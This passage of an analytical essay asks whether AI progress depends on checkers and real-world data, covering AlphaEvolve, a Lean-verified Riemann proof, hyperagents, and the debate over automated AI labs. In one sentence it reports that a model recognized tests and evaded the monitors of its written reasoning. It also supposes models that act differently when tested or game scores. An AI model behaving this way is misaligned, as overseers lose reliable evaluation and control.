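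Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for matrices of complex numbers that takes 48. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas, without knowing how the system found it.

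Google also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. People had chosen problems that a program could score, so these percentages don't apply to mathematics in general.

Google then had AlphaEvolve work on a circuit that multiplies matrices in its AI chips. The system removed some bits that the circuit didn't need. Engineers could confirm that the smaller circuit still gave the right outputs, and Google put the change into the design of an upcoming chip.

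Chip layout has no check as exact as counting a method's 48 multiplications, and researchers have disputed how well an AI system does it. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that a Google system trained to arrange the large components on a chip matched or beat human designers in under six hours. Calculating how fast a finished chip will run takes a lot of computation, so the system learned from a quick estimate based on wire length and how crowded the layout was. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the method and found that an older search technique often did better. Google's researchers replied that the test had left out the system's advance training on other chips and used much less computing power.

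Trials also get cheaper over time. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a search that costs $4 million now would cost about $1,000 in six years. The report lists AlphaEvolve's circuits and several new mathematical proofs among the results that might become affordable to almost anyone. But cheaper computing doesn't make a poor checker more accurate, so it helps most in fields that already have an accurate one.

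### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Volunteers have written a shared library for it, called Mathlib, with definitions and theorems from much of mathematics.

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. One manuscript concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that researchers who analyzed the proof found many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never combined.

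In September OpenAI had also claimed to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the company reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that OpenAI had followed the same route he and a colleague were already taking. OpenAI also strongly denies accusations that it used unpublished research mathematicians had shared with its tools. If Buckmaster is right, the agents' success is weaker evidence that they could have chosen a promising direction themselves.

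The colleague was Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On 20 November 2026 he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which are closely linked to how the prime numbers are spread out. It is that all of these points lie on a single line, apart from some simple ones that mathematicians understand well. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of a normal paper.

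The next day the Lean and Mathlib organizations certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the organizations ran several independent checkers, two of which are formally proven never to accept an incorrect argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

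A proof can pass a proof checker and still prove the wrong theorem. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its model had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for over 30 years, and a proof checker confirmed the solution. But Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had solved the easier of two versions of the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Paul Erdős had left out an important condition in two of his three papers on the problem. Without it, the answer followed from a known result.

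The Riemann hypothesis was safer from this mistake because people had written the formal statement before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the statement was added to Mathlib. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Writing that statement took expert understanding, but once it was written, Lean could check any number of attempted proofs.

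### The status of the Riemann proof

By early December 2026, there was very little doubt that the proof was correct. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalized version, which covers a family of similar functions. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, calls that version vastly more important.

No journal had published an account that people could read. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected that reaching human understanding would be arduous. The institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

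At ten seconds a line, reading 17 million lines of code would take someone almost 24 years of full-time work. Much of the code is padding, and *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team cut it to some 76,000 lines, which a person could read at the same speed in five or six weeks. Shortening a proof is well suited to data-driven progress, because a program can count the lines and Lean can confirm that the shorter version still works. But no program can measure whether a reader now understands why the hypothesis is true.

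Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". Mathematicians also want theory building, their term for inventing the concepts that explain why something is true. Many had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need new theories. James Maynard of Oxford says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

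Some mathematicians think a proof without an explanation misses the point. Eugenia Cheng compares such a proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering (*What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, The Week). Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that producing new mathematics may no longer be much of a bottleneck. If so, the slow part will be explaining the new mathematics, and there is no checker for explanations.

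Alpöge's position resembles that of the Go builders. He steered the project towards a promising approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he has limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof and credits Claude with at least one specific choice in the argument. bdnews24's *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad criticized him for releasing a proof that he didn't fully understand. With Lean, he could know that the proof was right without understanding all of it.

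The proof may still have depended on understanding. Alpöge is an expert who knew where to look, and Claude may understand a good deal of the mathematics, though it's unclear what understanding means in a language model. The proof also draws on a wide range of modern number theory. But experts are poor at predicting which problems need a new idea. In August, Anthropic said that it was working on the hypothesis with Claude and didn't expect the methods to lead to a proof.

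### Skill at improving does not carry over by itself

A system that gets better at solving problems in one domain may be no better at improving itself for another. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. It makes a modified copy of itself, tests the copy on programming problems and keeps it in an archive, from which it picks the parents of later copies. As it gets better at solving programming problems, it also gets better at changing its own code. Other domains lack this link, so an agent that learned to write better poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its code.

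*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta and several universities, tested this. In the original machine, a fixed procedure used past results to choose what to improve next, and people had written that procedure with coding in mind. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program. The system can edit all of that program, including how it decides what to improve.

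The two designs did about equally well at coding. On a full set of programming problems, the original machine's score rose from 0.142 to 0.307 and the hyperagents' from 0.084 to 0.267. In the next test, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, or write a reward function (the formula that scores a robot's movements in training) for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median scores of five runs on tasks that the agents hadn't trained on.

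| System | Predicting paper decisions | Designing robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original machine, with instructions that people rewrote for each domain | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents whose improving part could not change | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the problem, since guessing at random would be right about half the time. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the later gain came from learning the format. The original machine often failed to learn even that, although at least one of its five runs seems to have done much better than the median.

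The hyperagents' lead over the machine with rewritten instructions wasn't statistically significant in either domain. They did work that people would otherwise have to do for each new field, which is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that they did it better than people.

The training task was to make the robot walk forward, and the test was to get its body as high off the ground as possible. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, while the customized machine often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. This advantage is hard to see in the scores.

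Some of the skill at improving did carry over to a new domain. Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents that had already worked on paper review and robotics tasks build agents to grade solutions to olympiad-level maths problems. After 50 rounds the new agents had gained 0.630, while a fresh hyperagent had gained nothing. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes tools the system built for itself, including a record of how each version had performed and notes on what to combine next. The system also detected that 94% of its verdicts on papers were "accept" and corrected this. These methods are useful in almost any field.

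But people had supplied a way to score results in each domain. A physics simulator measured the robot, and experts had graded the maths solutions. Zhang and colleagues chose paper review because it has no objective right answer, but even there the AI was scored on how well it matched the conferences' published decisions. Those decisions are noisy, as the two NeurIPS committees showed.

The system also couldn't change its underlying language model, the tasks or how it was scored. In a side experiment, it could change how it chose which versions to build on, and it found methods that beat random choice but not the method people had designed. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

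### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers overrate their own understanding. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he describes a pattern he sees across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a field into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress levels off. General methods that use more and more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually do much better.

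Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and AlphaFold 3's simpler design also fits the pattern. If he is right, lacking skill in the target domain hardly handicaps a builder in the long run, and adding too much expert knowledge can hold a system back.

All four of his examples have a clear measure of success, though. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recognizer gets a word right or wrong, so researchers could see when the general method had overtaken the expert one. The examples support the lesson well for fields like these, but they provide no evidence about fields where nobody could have measured success.

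Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still put a lot of ingenuity into the supposedly general methods. For example, people designed the networks that transformed computer vision to treat a cat in the left corner of a picture like a cat in the right corner. Sutton acknowledges this example but regards it as a small exception.

Sutton's argument is also about knowledge of the target domain, such as chess strategy, not knowledge of learning algorithms. When the target domain is AI research, the two kinds of knowledge are the same, so it matters whether researchers can improve learning algorithms without understanding them.

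### Alchemy and steam engines

Researchers argued publicly about this question in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier, said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists, he said, had invented useful ways to work metal, dye cloth and make glass, but had also thought they could cure diseases with leeches and turn base metals into gold. He said alchemy was good enough for sharing photos, but he didn't want it behind systems that affected health care and public debate. He asked for simple experiments and theorems that would explain why the field's tricks worked.

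Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, replied online that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has often come before theory. People had telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before they understood much about aerodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because a similar demand for theory had once led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years.

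Batch normalization, one of Rahimi's examples, supports LeCun's position better than Rahimi's. The method rescales the signals inside a network during training. It came out in 2015 with the explanation that it helped by keeping the signals reaching each layer from shifting. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues added noise that made the signals shift more, and the networks still trained well. So reduced shifting was probably not why the method helped, or at least not the main reason. By then researchers had been using batch normalization successfully for three years.

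They could do that because they measured how quickly each network learned. People could also measure the results in LeCun's examples. The owner of a steam engine could compare the water it pumped with the coal it burned, and anyone could see whether an aeroplane had left the ground. People can make practical progress before they have a theory when they can see failures and try again.

Rahimi's worry is more serious when a failure is hard to detect or too expensive to repeat. Suppose a trick speeds up training in 50 small runs and nobody knows why. Another small run that fails wastes only a few hours, but if the trick stops working in a run that takes three months on most of the company's chips, the company loses those three months. A theory of when the trick works could be very useful before the large run, though good predictions from medium-sized runs might be enough.

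### Where a score is missing

A company's strategy is hard to improve by trial because there are so few trials. Suppose a new way of launching products raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would have to try about 390 launches each way, which would take 390 years at two launches a year. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 practice games a second, so it could play that many games in under a minute.

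Competitors would also copy the new method long before the experiment ended, which might remove the method's advantage. The records a system could learn from usually contain a chief executive's account of a decision, but not the options that nobody wrote down.

Some parts of running a company can be scored. A company can show two versions of a web page to 10,000 people each, or test a rule for ordering stock on last year's sales. An AI system could be superhuman at many such tasks and still have no such score to learn from when deciding whether to enter a new market.

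AI alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, has a similar split. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which gets feedback from experiments, from conceptual alignment research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs settle much and people have to rely on whether an argument seems right. Conceptual research includes working out which kinds of AI failure to prepare for and judging whether an experiment on weak models has any bearing on strong ones.

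Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong project involved both kinds of work. Raising the score was empirical. The conceptual question was whether a small model teaching a larger one resembles people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Nobody can test this directly until such an AI exists.

Carlsmith expects empirical work to be easier to automate safely, because people can judge the results and train systems on them. He hopes the automated empirical work would then help with the conceptual part. This seems reasonable, but it assumes the experiments give accurate results. An AI system may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and then even empirical research no longer has an accurate check. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests was better at evading the programs that monitor its written reasoning.

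### A difference in kind or a lack of checkers

The history of the last few years is mostly evidence against a divide in kind, in which some tasks would demand understanding however many examples and scores a system had. Before the Protein Data Bank and CASP, predicting a protein's shape would have looked like a job for someone who understood folding. Many mathematicians believed much the same of the Riemann hypothesis. People's own understanding also depends a lot on examples and feedback. An experienced contract lawyer has seen hundreds of disputes and learned the outcomes of many.

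So the divide seems to come mainly from a lack of checkers and of the records and trials that make them useful. But people can't always build a missing checker by trying harder. A company can't rerun the year it entered a market. Testing whether people can control an AI far more capable than they are would require such an AI, and if the test went badly, there might be no chance to repeat it.

Building a checker also takes understanding. Two people had to know what the Riemann hypothesis means to write it in Lean, and Wen and colleagues had to keep closing loopholes in their scoring system. This work is worthwhile when one checker can judge millions of attempts, but much less so in strategy or conceptual research, where each new question may need its own checker.

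A builder without skill in the target domain is in a good position if a checker already exists or experts can write one in advance. For conceptual alignment research, the nearest substitute for a checker is the opinion of experts, who disagree about some of the most basic questions. A system that learned from their approval could become very good at writing arguments that convince them, and they would have no independent way to find out whether the arguments were right.

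## Can an automated laboratory build skills for which it has no real-world data?

Suppose an AI company has completely automated AI research, and each model it builds does this work better than the last. The company has plenty of chips and the whole public internet, but no clients, patients or factories. A year later, it might have a system that is superhuman at law, medicine and business as well as at AI research, or one that is superhuman at AI research and mediocre at most other things.

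### The case that everything else follows

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made the best-known argument for the first outcome in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that AI at first only has to do AI research, which people can do entirely on computers. It can leave until later the jobs that need better robots or biology laboratories, which are often why people doubt that AI will change much soon. He expects that a company could then run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers and fit ten years of progress in algorithms into one. On the trend he uses, ten years of progress would let the same chips do about 100,000 times as much.

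In his account, the other skills come next. If the first automated researchers are bad at some kind of office work, they will soon work out why and fix it. They will also solve robotics, which he regards as mainly a problem of learning algorithms, and a billion automated scientists and engineers will then do a century's worth of research within years. His list of things that could slow AI research down includes a shortage of chips for experiments but not a lack of data about other fields. He concedes that there is no store of robot movements comparable to the internet's text, but he expects simulation and other clever methods to make up for it.

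*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), the scenario in which AI research eventually goes 100 times faster, has a similar sequence. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its models above all to do AI research. By January 2027 it updates its newest model every day with data produced by the previous day's version. During that year its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing every person at every task, though Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly take five times as long. OpenBrain also uses data from outside the company, paying people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks.

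The crucial step is finding a better way for models to learn. In a comment on a 2025 essay by Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that once AI can do all the coding, discoveries he would otherwise expect around 2032 will come within the same year. One of them is a way for models to keep learning on the job.

Such a discovery would matter because today's models need far more data than people do. According to Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Larger models alone wouldn't close the gap. Patel calculates from published scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to its size and its data, that even making a model infinitely large would reduce the data needed for the same performance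 only about tenfold.

Suppose a lawyer becomes good at contract disputes after seeing 500 of them, but a model trained by current methods would need 500 million, more than any country has had. If the automated researchers found an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, 500 would be enough, and the company could buy the records from one large law firm. The same algorithm would let models learn thousands of other skills from little data.

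### Reed's argument, step by step

Tom Reed thinks this won't work from inside a data centre. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay from May, he argues that even full automation of AI research would not quickly produce a system that is superhuman across the board:

1. A system can't get good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
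3. Learning more from each example won't help, because for most work the relevant data don't exist at all.
4. Simulated practice won't help either, because a builder can't judge success at a task it doesn't understand, and because some of the data come into being only when real people make real choices.
5. So the data will come from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy themselves.

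As evidence that skill needs practice, he points to the uneven abilities of AI systems. Some models outscored Stanford Law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that sells practice environments for AI models. By its account, one engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects a single failure of a leading model. If models gained skills together, developers wouldn't need to buy a separate environment for each one.

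This is good evidence about current training methods but weaker evidence about what automated researchers might invent. Reed admits that he could be wrong about how well reinforcement learning generalizes. He adds that if the companies had achieved broad generalization, they should have been able to show it after more than a year of heavy investment.

The internet holds a great deal of writing about most kinds of work but few records of the work itself, and having such records is one of the conditions that favour data-driven progress. Reed compares the usual way of training a language model to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Coding is the main exception, because a program's text is the work. Reed says there is no equivalent of GitHub, the site where programmers share their code, for raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group.

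He asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make the training data. He thinks most kinds of work now lack a comparable source of data, and that an algorithm that learns a thousand times as much from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.

Reed's point holds when there are no examples at all, which is rare. Courts publish judgments, companies file accounts, and retired executives write memoirs that record some of what they did. A learner that needs millions of examples can do little with 50 detailed case files, but one that learns as efficiently as a person could learn a lot from them. The point is strongest where the important part of the work is never written down, such as a negotiator's sense that the other side is about to concede.

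Simulation could make up for missing real-world data if the laboratory knew what to simulate, but Reed doubts that it would. He asks how a future model could tell whether its latest algorithm has made its successor better at winning elections if its only test of that skill is one it wrote itself.

He also gives a deeper reason, which he credits loosely to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, and until somebody offers a product, much of that information doesn't exist, so the AI company couldn't get it through better data collection. He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy from online guides, and within minutes the other players make the plan useless.

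This argument shows that an AI system couldn't know what customers will do, but human founders can't know either, and they have to act anyway. To be superhuman at starting companies, a system only has to guess better than the best of them. However, those founders have had some practice, which the system can't get inside a data centre.

### Better scores without better abilities

The essay's title comes from Goodhart's law. Reed predicts that an isolated laboratory would see its scores rise with each generation and mistake this for progress towards superhuman skill in everything.

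Suppose the laboratory's AI researchers write a test for a model meant to run a law office. They can score whether a contract has all the required clauses, whether the citations are real and whether the invoices add up, but not whether a client would trust the advice, so they leave that out or guess at it. They keep every change that raises the score, and after ten generations the model gets 99%. But if the items they could score make up half of the job and the model was always weak at the other half, it would still lose its clients. The laboratory couldn't discover this internally, because its AI researchers wrote the test from the same incomplete idea of the job that the model has.

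The prediction doesn't apply to AI research. The laboratory does that work every day, so it can see whether a new model improves its experiments. Reed allows a similar exception for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can be its own customer. So the acceleration in AI research could be real while the gains in medicine or politics are partly illusory.

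Even in coding, benchmark scores can overstate ability. Reed reports that on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems from real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accepted. An automatic grader can run a program to check whether the fault is gone, but a maintainer also cares whether the change is readable and whether it will cause problems in parts of the program that nobody tested.

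If a model scores 80% and maintainers would accept half of the solutions that pass, it has solved 40% of the problems to their standard. Its progress on the benchmark could still be real. If it scored 40% a year earlier, and half of its passing solutions were acceptable then too, its success rate by the maintainers' standard has doubled from 20%. Reed's stronger claim, that a company can raise the score without getting more code accepted, requires the acceptable share to fall as the score rises, say from a half to a quarter. Maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people, so the acceptance rate for the model's solutions would be more informative alongside the rate for human ones.

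Figures on finished software give Reed's argument some support. *Automation's Asymptote*, an MBI Deep Dives investment newsletter that discusses his essay, cites research on more than 100,000 developers in which coding agents raised the amount of code written by about 180% but the amount released by only about 30%. Coding has the best automatic graders of any large profession, so if they miss this much, a test that AI researchers wrote for a job they had never seen done would probably miss more.

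A software company can narrow the gap by collecting thousands of verdicts from maintainers and training a better checker on them. An isolated laboratory could not do the same for law or medicine because it would have no experts in those fields to ask.

### Go programs that lose to weaker players

A simulation of Go leaves nothing out, but superhuman Go programs still turned out to have large holes in their ability.

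KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and plays far better than any person. In 2022 researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an attacker to beat it by playing against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, although amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo kept judging the ring to be safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur in the group, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

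This weakness has been hard to fix. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. The researchers later tested that fix and two others: training the program against one new attacker after another, and building a program on a different kind of network. The fixes stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three programs, mostly with new versions of the same encirclement.

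This supports Reed's doubts about practice that a system makes for itself. KataGo trained on millions of perfectly scored games, but it played them against versions of itself, which rarely or never tried this plan. An AI lawyer that practised only against copies of itself could have a similar blind spot, and an opposing human lawyer would have good reason to look for it.

However, the attacker was also a program that learned by trial inside a computer, and it found the weakness without a human expert. An automated laboratory could therefore run such attacks on its own systems, but only where it has the exact rules. An attacker trained in a simulated courtroom would find faults in the simulation as readily as faults in the AI lawyer, and the laboratory couldn't tell them apart. KataGo remains superhuman against anyone who plays normally, so this kind of weakness matters most in work with opponents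 who search for it, such as litigation, trading or war.

### Does a way of learning carry over?

The most detailed reply to this kind of argument is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). It addresses the objection in general and relies on a distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm mastered both. The transformer was designed for language and now also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved among hunters, and people now use it to do string theory.

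Forethought expects the final model's learning algorithm to be at least as efficient as a person's, and to work on law as well as on the tasks the laboratory used to develop it. It doesn't expect the model to know already how to run a law office. The laboratory could check the algorithm before release by developing it on coding and maths, then seeing how quickly models using it learned World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or an awkward government computer system. If the algorithm coped with all of these, it would probably cope with a law office. Evolution selected human learning only for survival and reproduction, yet people can also use it to learn other things.

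Reed anticipated that a laboratory might discover such an algorithm, but he doubts that AI researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a diverse set of real problems. This is probably the weakest part of his argument, since the laboratory can compare the two on the many varied tasks that already exist on computers. The tasks can be quite unlike law, as long as they differ from one another about as much as they differ from law. An algorithm that does well on all of them is then unlikely to depend on a trick that works on only one. However, few digital tasks come with feedback as late and vague as a client's, and an algorithm that has never faced such feedback might handle it badly.

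Forethought grants that data will be a problem earlier in the process, when AI researchers still learn inefficiently. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If AI researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and the next model may be worse at using the new design than the old one. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. The company can make up for it by generating a large and varied set of examples, which takes time and chips. Similarly, collecting data from human experts is easier than making data better than any expert could produce.

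These are data shortages inside AI research, the one field where the laboratory has access to the real work. Forethought expects them to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, since they should slow every step by about the same factor. If successive doublings would have taken 30, 21 and 15 days and each now takes 50% longer, they take about 45, 32 and 23 days, so each is still shorter than the last. This conclusion depends on the slowdown factor staying constant. If the factor grew by half at each step, because every new design was further from anything people had written about, the doublings would take about 45, 48 and 51 days. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the whole process take more than twice as long.

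### How the missing data might arrive

Forethought agrees with Reed that the company would lack data on most real-world jobs when the burst of AI research ended, but they disagree about how long it would take to collect that data. Forethought suggests that for each job 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would give about 300 years of experience in four months. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year. Reed expects that putting AI to work in one part of the economy after another would be slow and expensive.

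Recordings of what people do suit jobs where a good result is visible straight away, but they are much less useful where the result comes late. If 1,000 founders wore cameras for four months, the company would have 300 years of founders' work on record without knowing which businesses would succeed. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that agents have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites because Amazon won't let a thousand bots practise on its checkout page, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Companies get round this by building copies of common programs, but nobody can build a copy of an election and rerun it with one speech changed.

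The table gives a rough idea of what an isolated laboratory could practise and what it would have to get from outside.

| Skill | Practice available in a data centre | What has to come from outside | Wait for a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using office software | Copies of common programs | The unusual systems of particular firms | Minutes |
| Designing a military drone | Simulated flight | Crashed prototypes, advice from soldiers | Days to months |
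| Drafting contracts | Published contracts and judgments | What clients accept, which clauses lead to disputes | Weeks to years |
| Developing a drug | Models of proteins and other molecules | Laboratory tests and trials in patients | Years |
| Starting a company | Case histories, simulated customers | Real customers | Years |

A system with little real experience might learn more from it through what Patel calls dreaming, where it builds a simulation from what it has seen and practises there. EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games, played dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. After two hours of real play, it would probably beat a person who had also played for only two hours. But EfficientZero started from real play and had a small, regular world to imitate. Patel calls extending the method to ordinary work much more speculative.

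Another reply to Reed is that real AI companies are not isolated, since the leading ones already have customers in most industries. Patel estimates that they use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that they waste most of what they could learn from doing so. But many business customers buy AI services only if the provider promises never to train on their data, and firms whose advantage lies in what they know have good reason to insist on this. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay such firms more than their expected profits, or train a private model for each firm. Private models would protect each firm's advantage, but each would learn from only one firm in an industry.

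More practice in coding and maths may also make models better at everything. Patel describes the companies' main bet as the idea that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will acquire a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and learn within a single session. He regards the question as open, but he sees one hint against the bet in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. If skill doesn't carry over from short work to long work of the same kind, it may not carry over from coding to business.

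thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks this makes ordinary work look harder than it is. Preparing a tax return takes hours, but it consists of small steps that a program or another model can check, and nearly all of them come up often. An accountant who meets something strange asks the client, and an AI system could do that too. This is a good answer for tax returns and for much office work. It is less good for deciding whether to take a case to court, where every step can be sound and the decision still wrong.

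None of these replies shows that a laboratory could gain superhuman skill in every field without contact with the world, but they suggest that Reed overstates how long that contact has to last. For work with quick, visible results, superhuman skill a year after release seems possible if the algorithms learn as efficiently as Forethought expects and firms cooperate. Where results take years, even an efficient learner has to wait for them, though it can study every past case in the meantime.

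### Learning on the job and pooling the results

Patel expects AI to become superhuman mainly through its use, which he called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in his 2025 essay. A person who learns a job passes on little or none of that knowledge, but copies of a model could combine what they learned in one shared model. If 10,000 copies each spent a year on contract disputes, together they would have as much experience as 250 lawyers with 40-year careers. Other copies would be learning accounting, plumbing supply and video editing at the same time. Such a model might become superhuman quite quickly with no further progress in algorithms.

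Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, made a calculation that gives an upper limit on how quickly a lab could build such skills. He estimates that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expects AI training runs of 10²⁷ soon. If a model learned as much as a person does from the same computation and data, one training run would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes. Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research to come before models learn that efficiently. Reed's objection also applies here, because the run would need 3,000 lifetimes' worth of experience, which Patel's copies at work could plausibly supply.

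The pooling needs a method that doesn't yet work well. A model can pick up a user's preferences after a few corrections, but it loses them when the session ends. Current systems that do learn from use need enormous numbers of people doing the same thing. The coding tool Cursor, for example, learns to predict programmers' next edits from over 400 million requests a day.

In his newer essay Patel sketches how this might change by the end of 2027:

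1. An agent works beside someone for a week and keeps the whole week in its working memory.
2. The user gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. If the verdict is good, the company trains the shared model, which has no memory of the week, to make the same predictions on real problems as the agent that does.
4. The next version starts with some of what the agent learned and can take on slightly less familiar work.

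The training in the third step, called on-policy self-distillation, changes the model only where the week's experience would have led it to act differently. The model learns from the week without memorizing it, much as an employee remembers the lesson of a failed project but forgets most of the details.

Goodhart's law applies even to a client's thumbs up. At the end of a week the client knows whether the agent was quick, polite and confident, but may not learn whether the contract was any good until it is tested in court three years later. If the company trained only on the weekly ratings, its AI lawyers could become superhuman at pleasing clients. To avoid this, the company would have to connect outcomes to the work that led to them, which today's firms often fail to do for their own staff.

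Patel and Reed agree that most of the decisive experience lies outside the data centre, and Reed concludes that whoever holds records of real work has more bargaining power than they realize. He thinks an AI company might do best to enter industries one at a time and run businesses itself. Either way, the first system to work in a field has to be good enough that clients will give it real work and keep it on while it learns, but it doesn't have to be superhuman. People in most professions expect roughly the same of a trainee.
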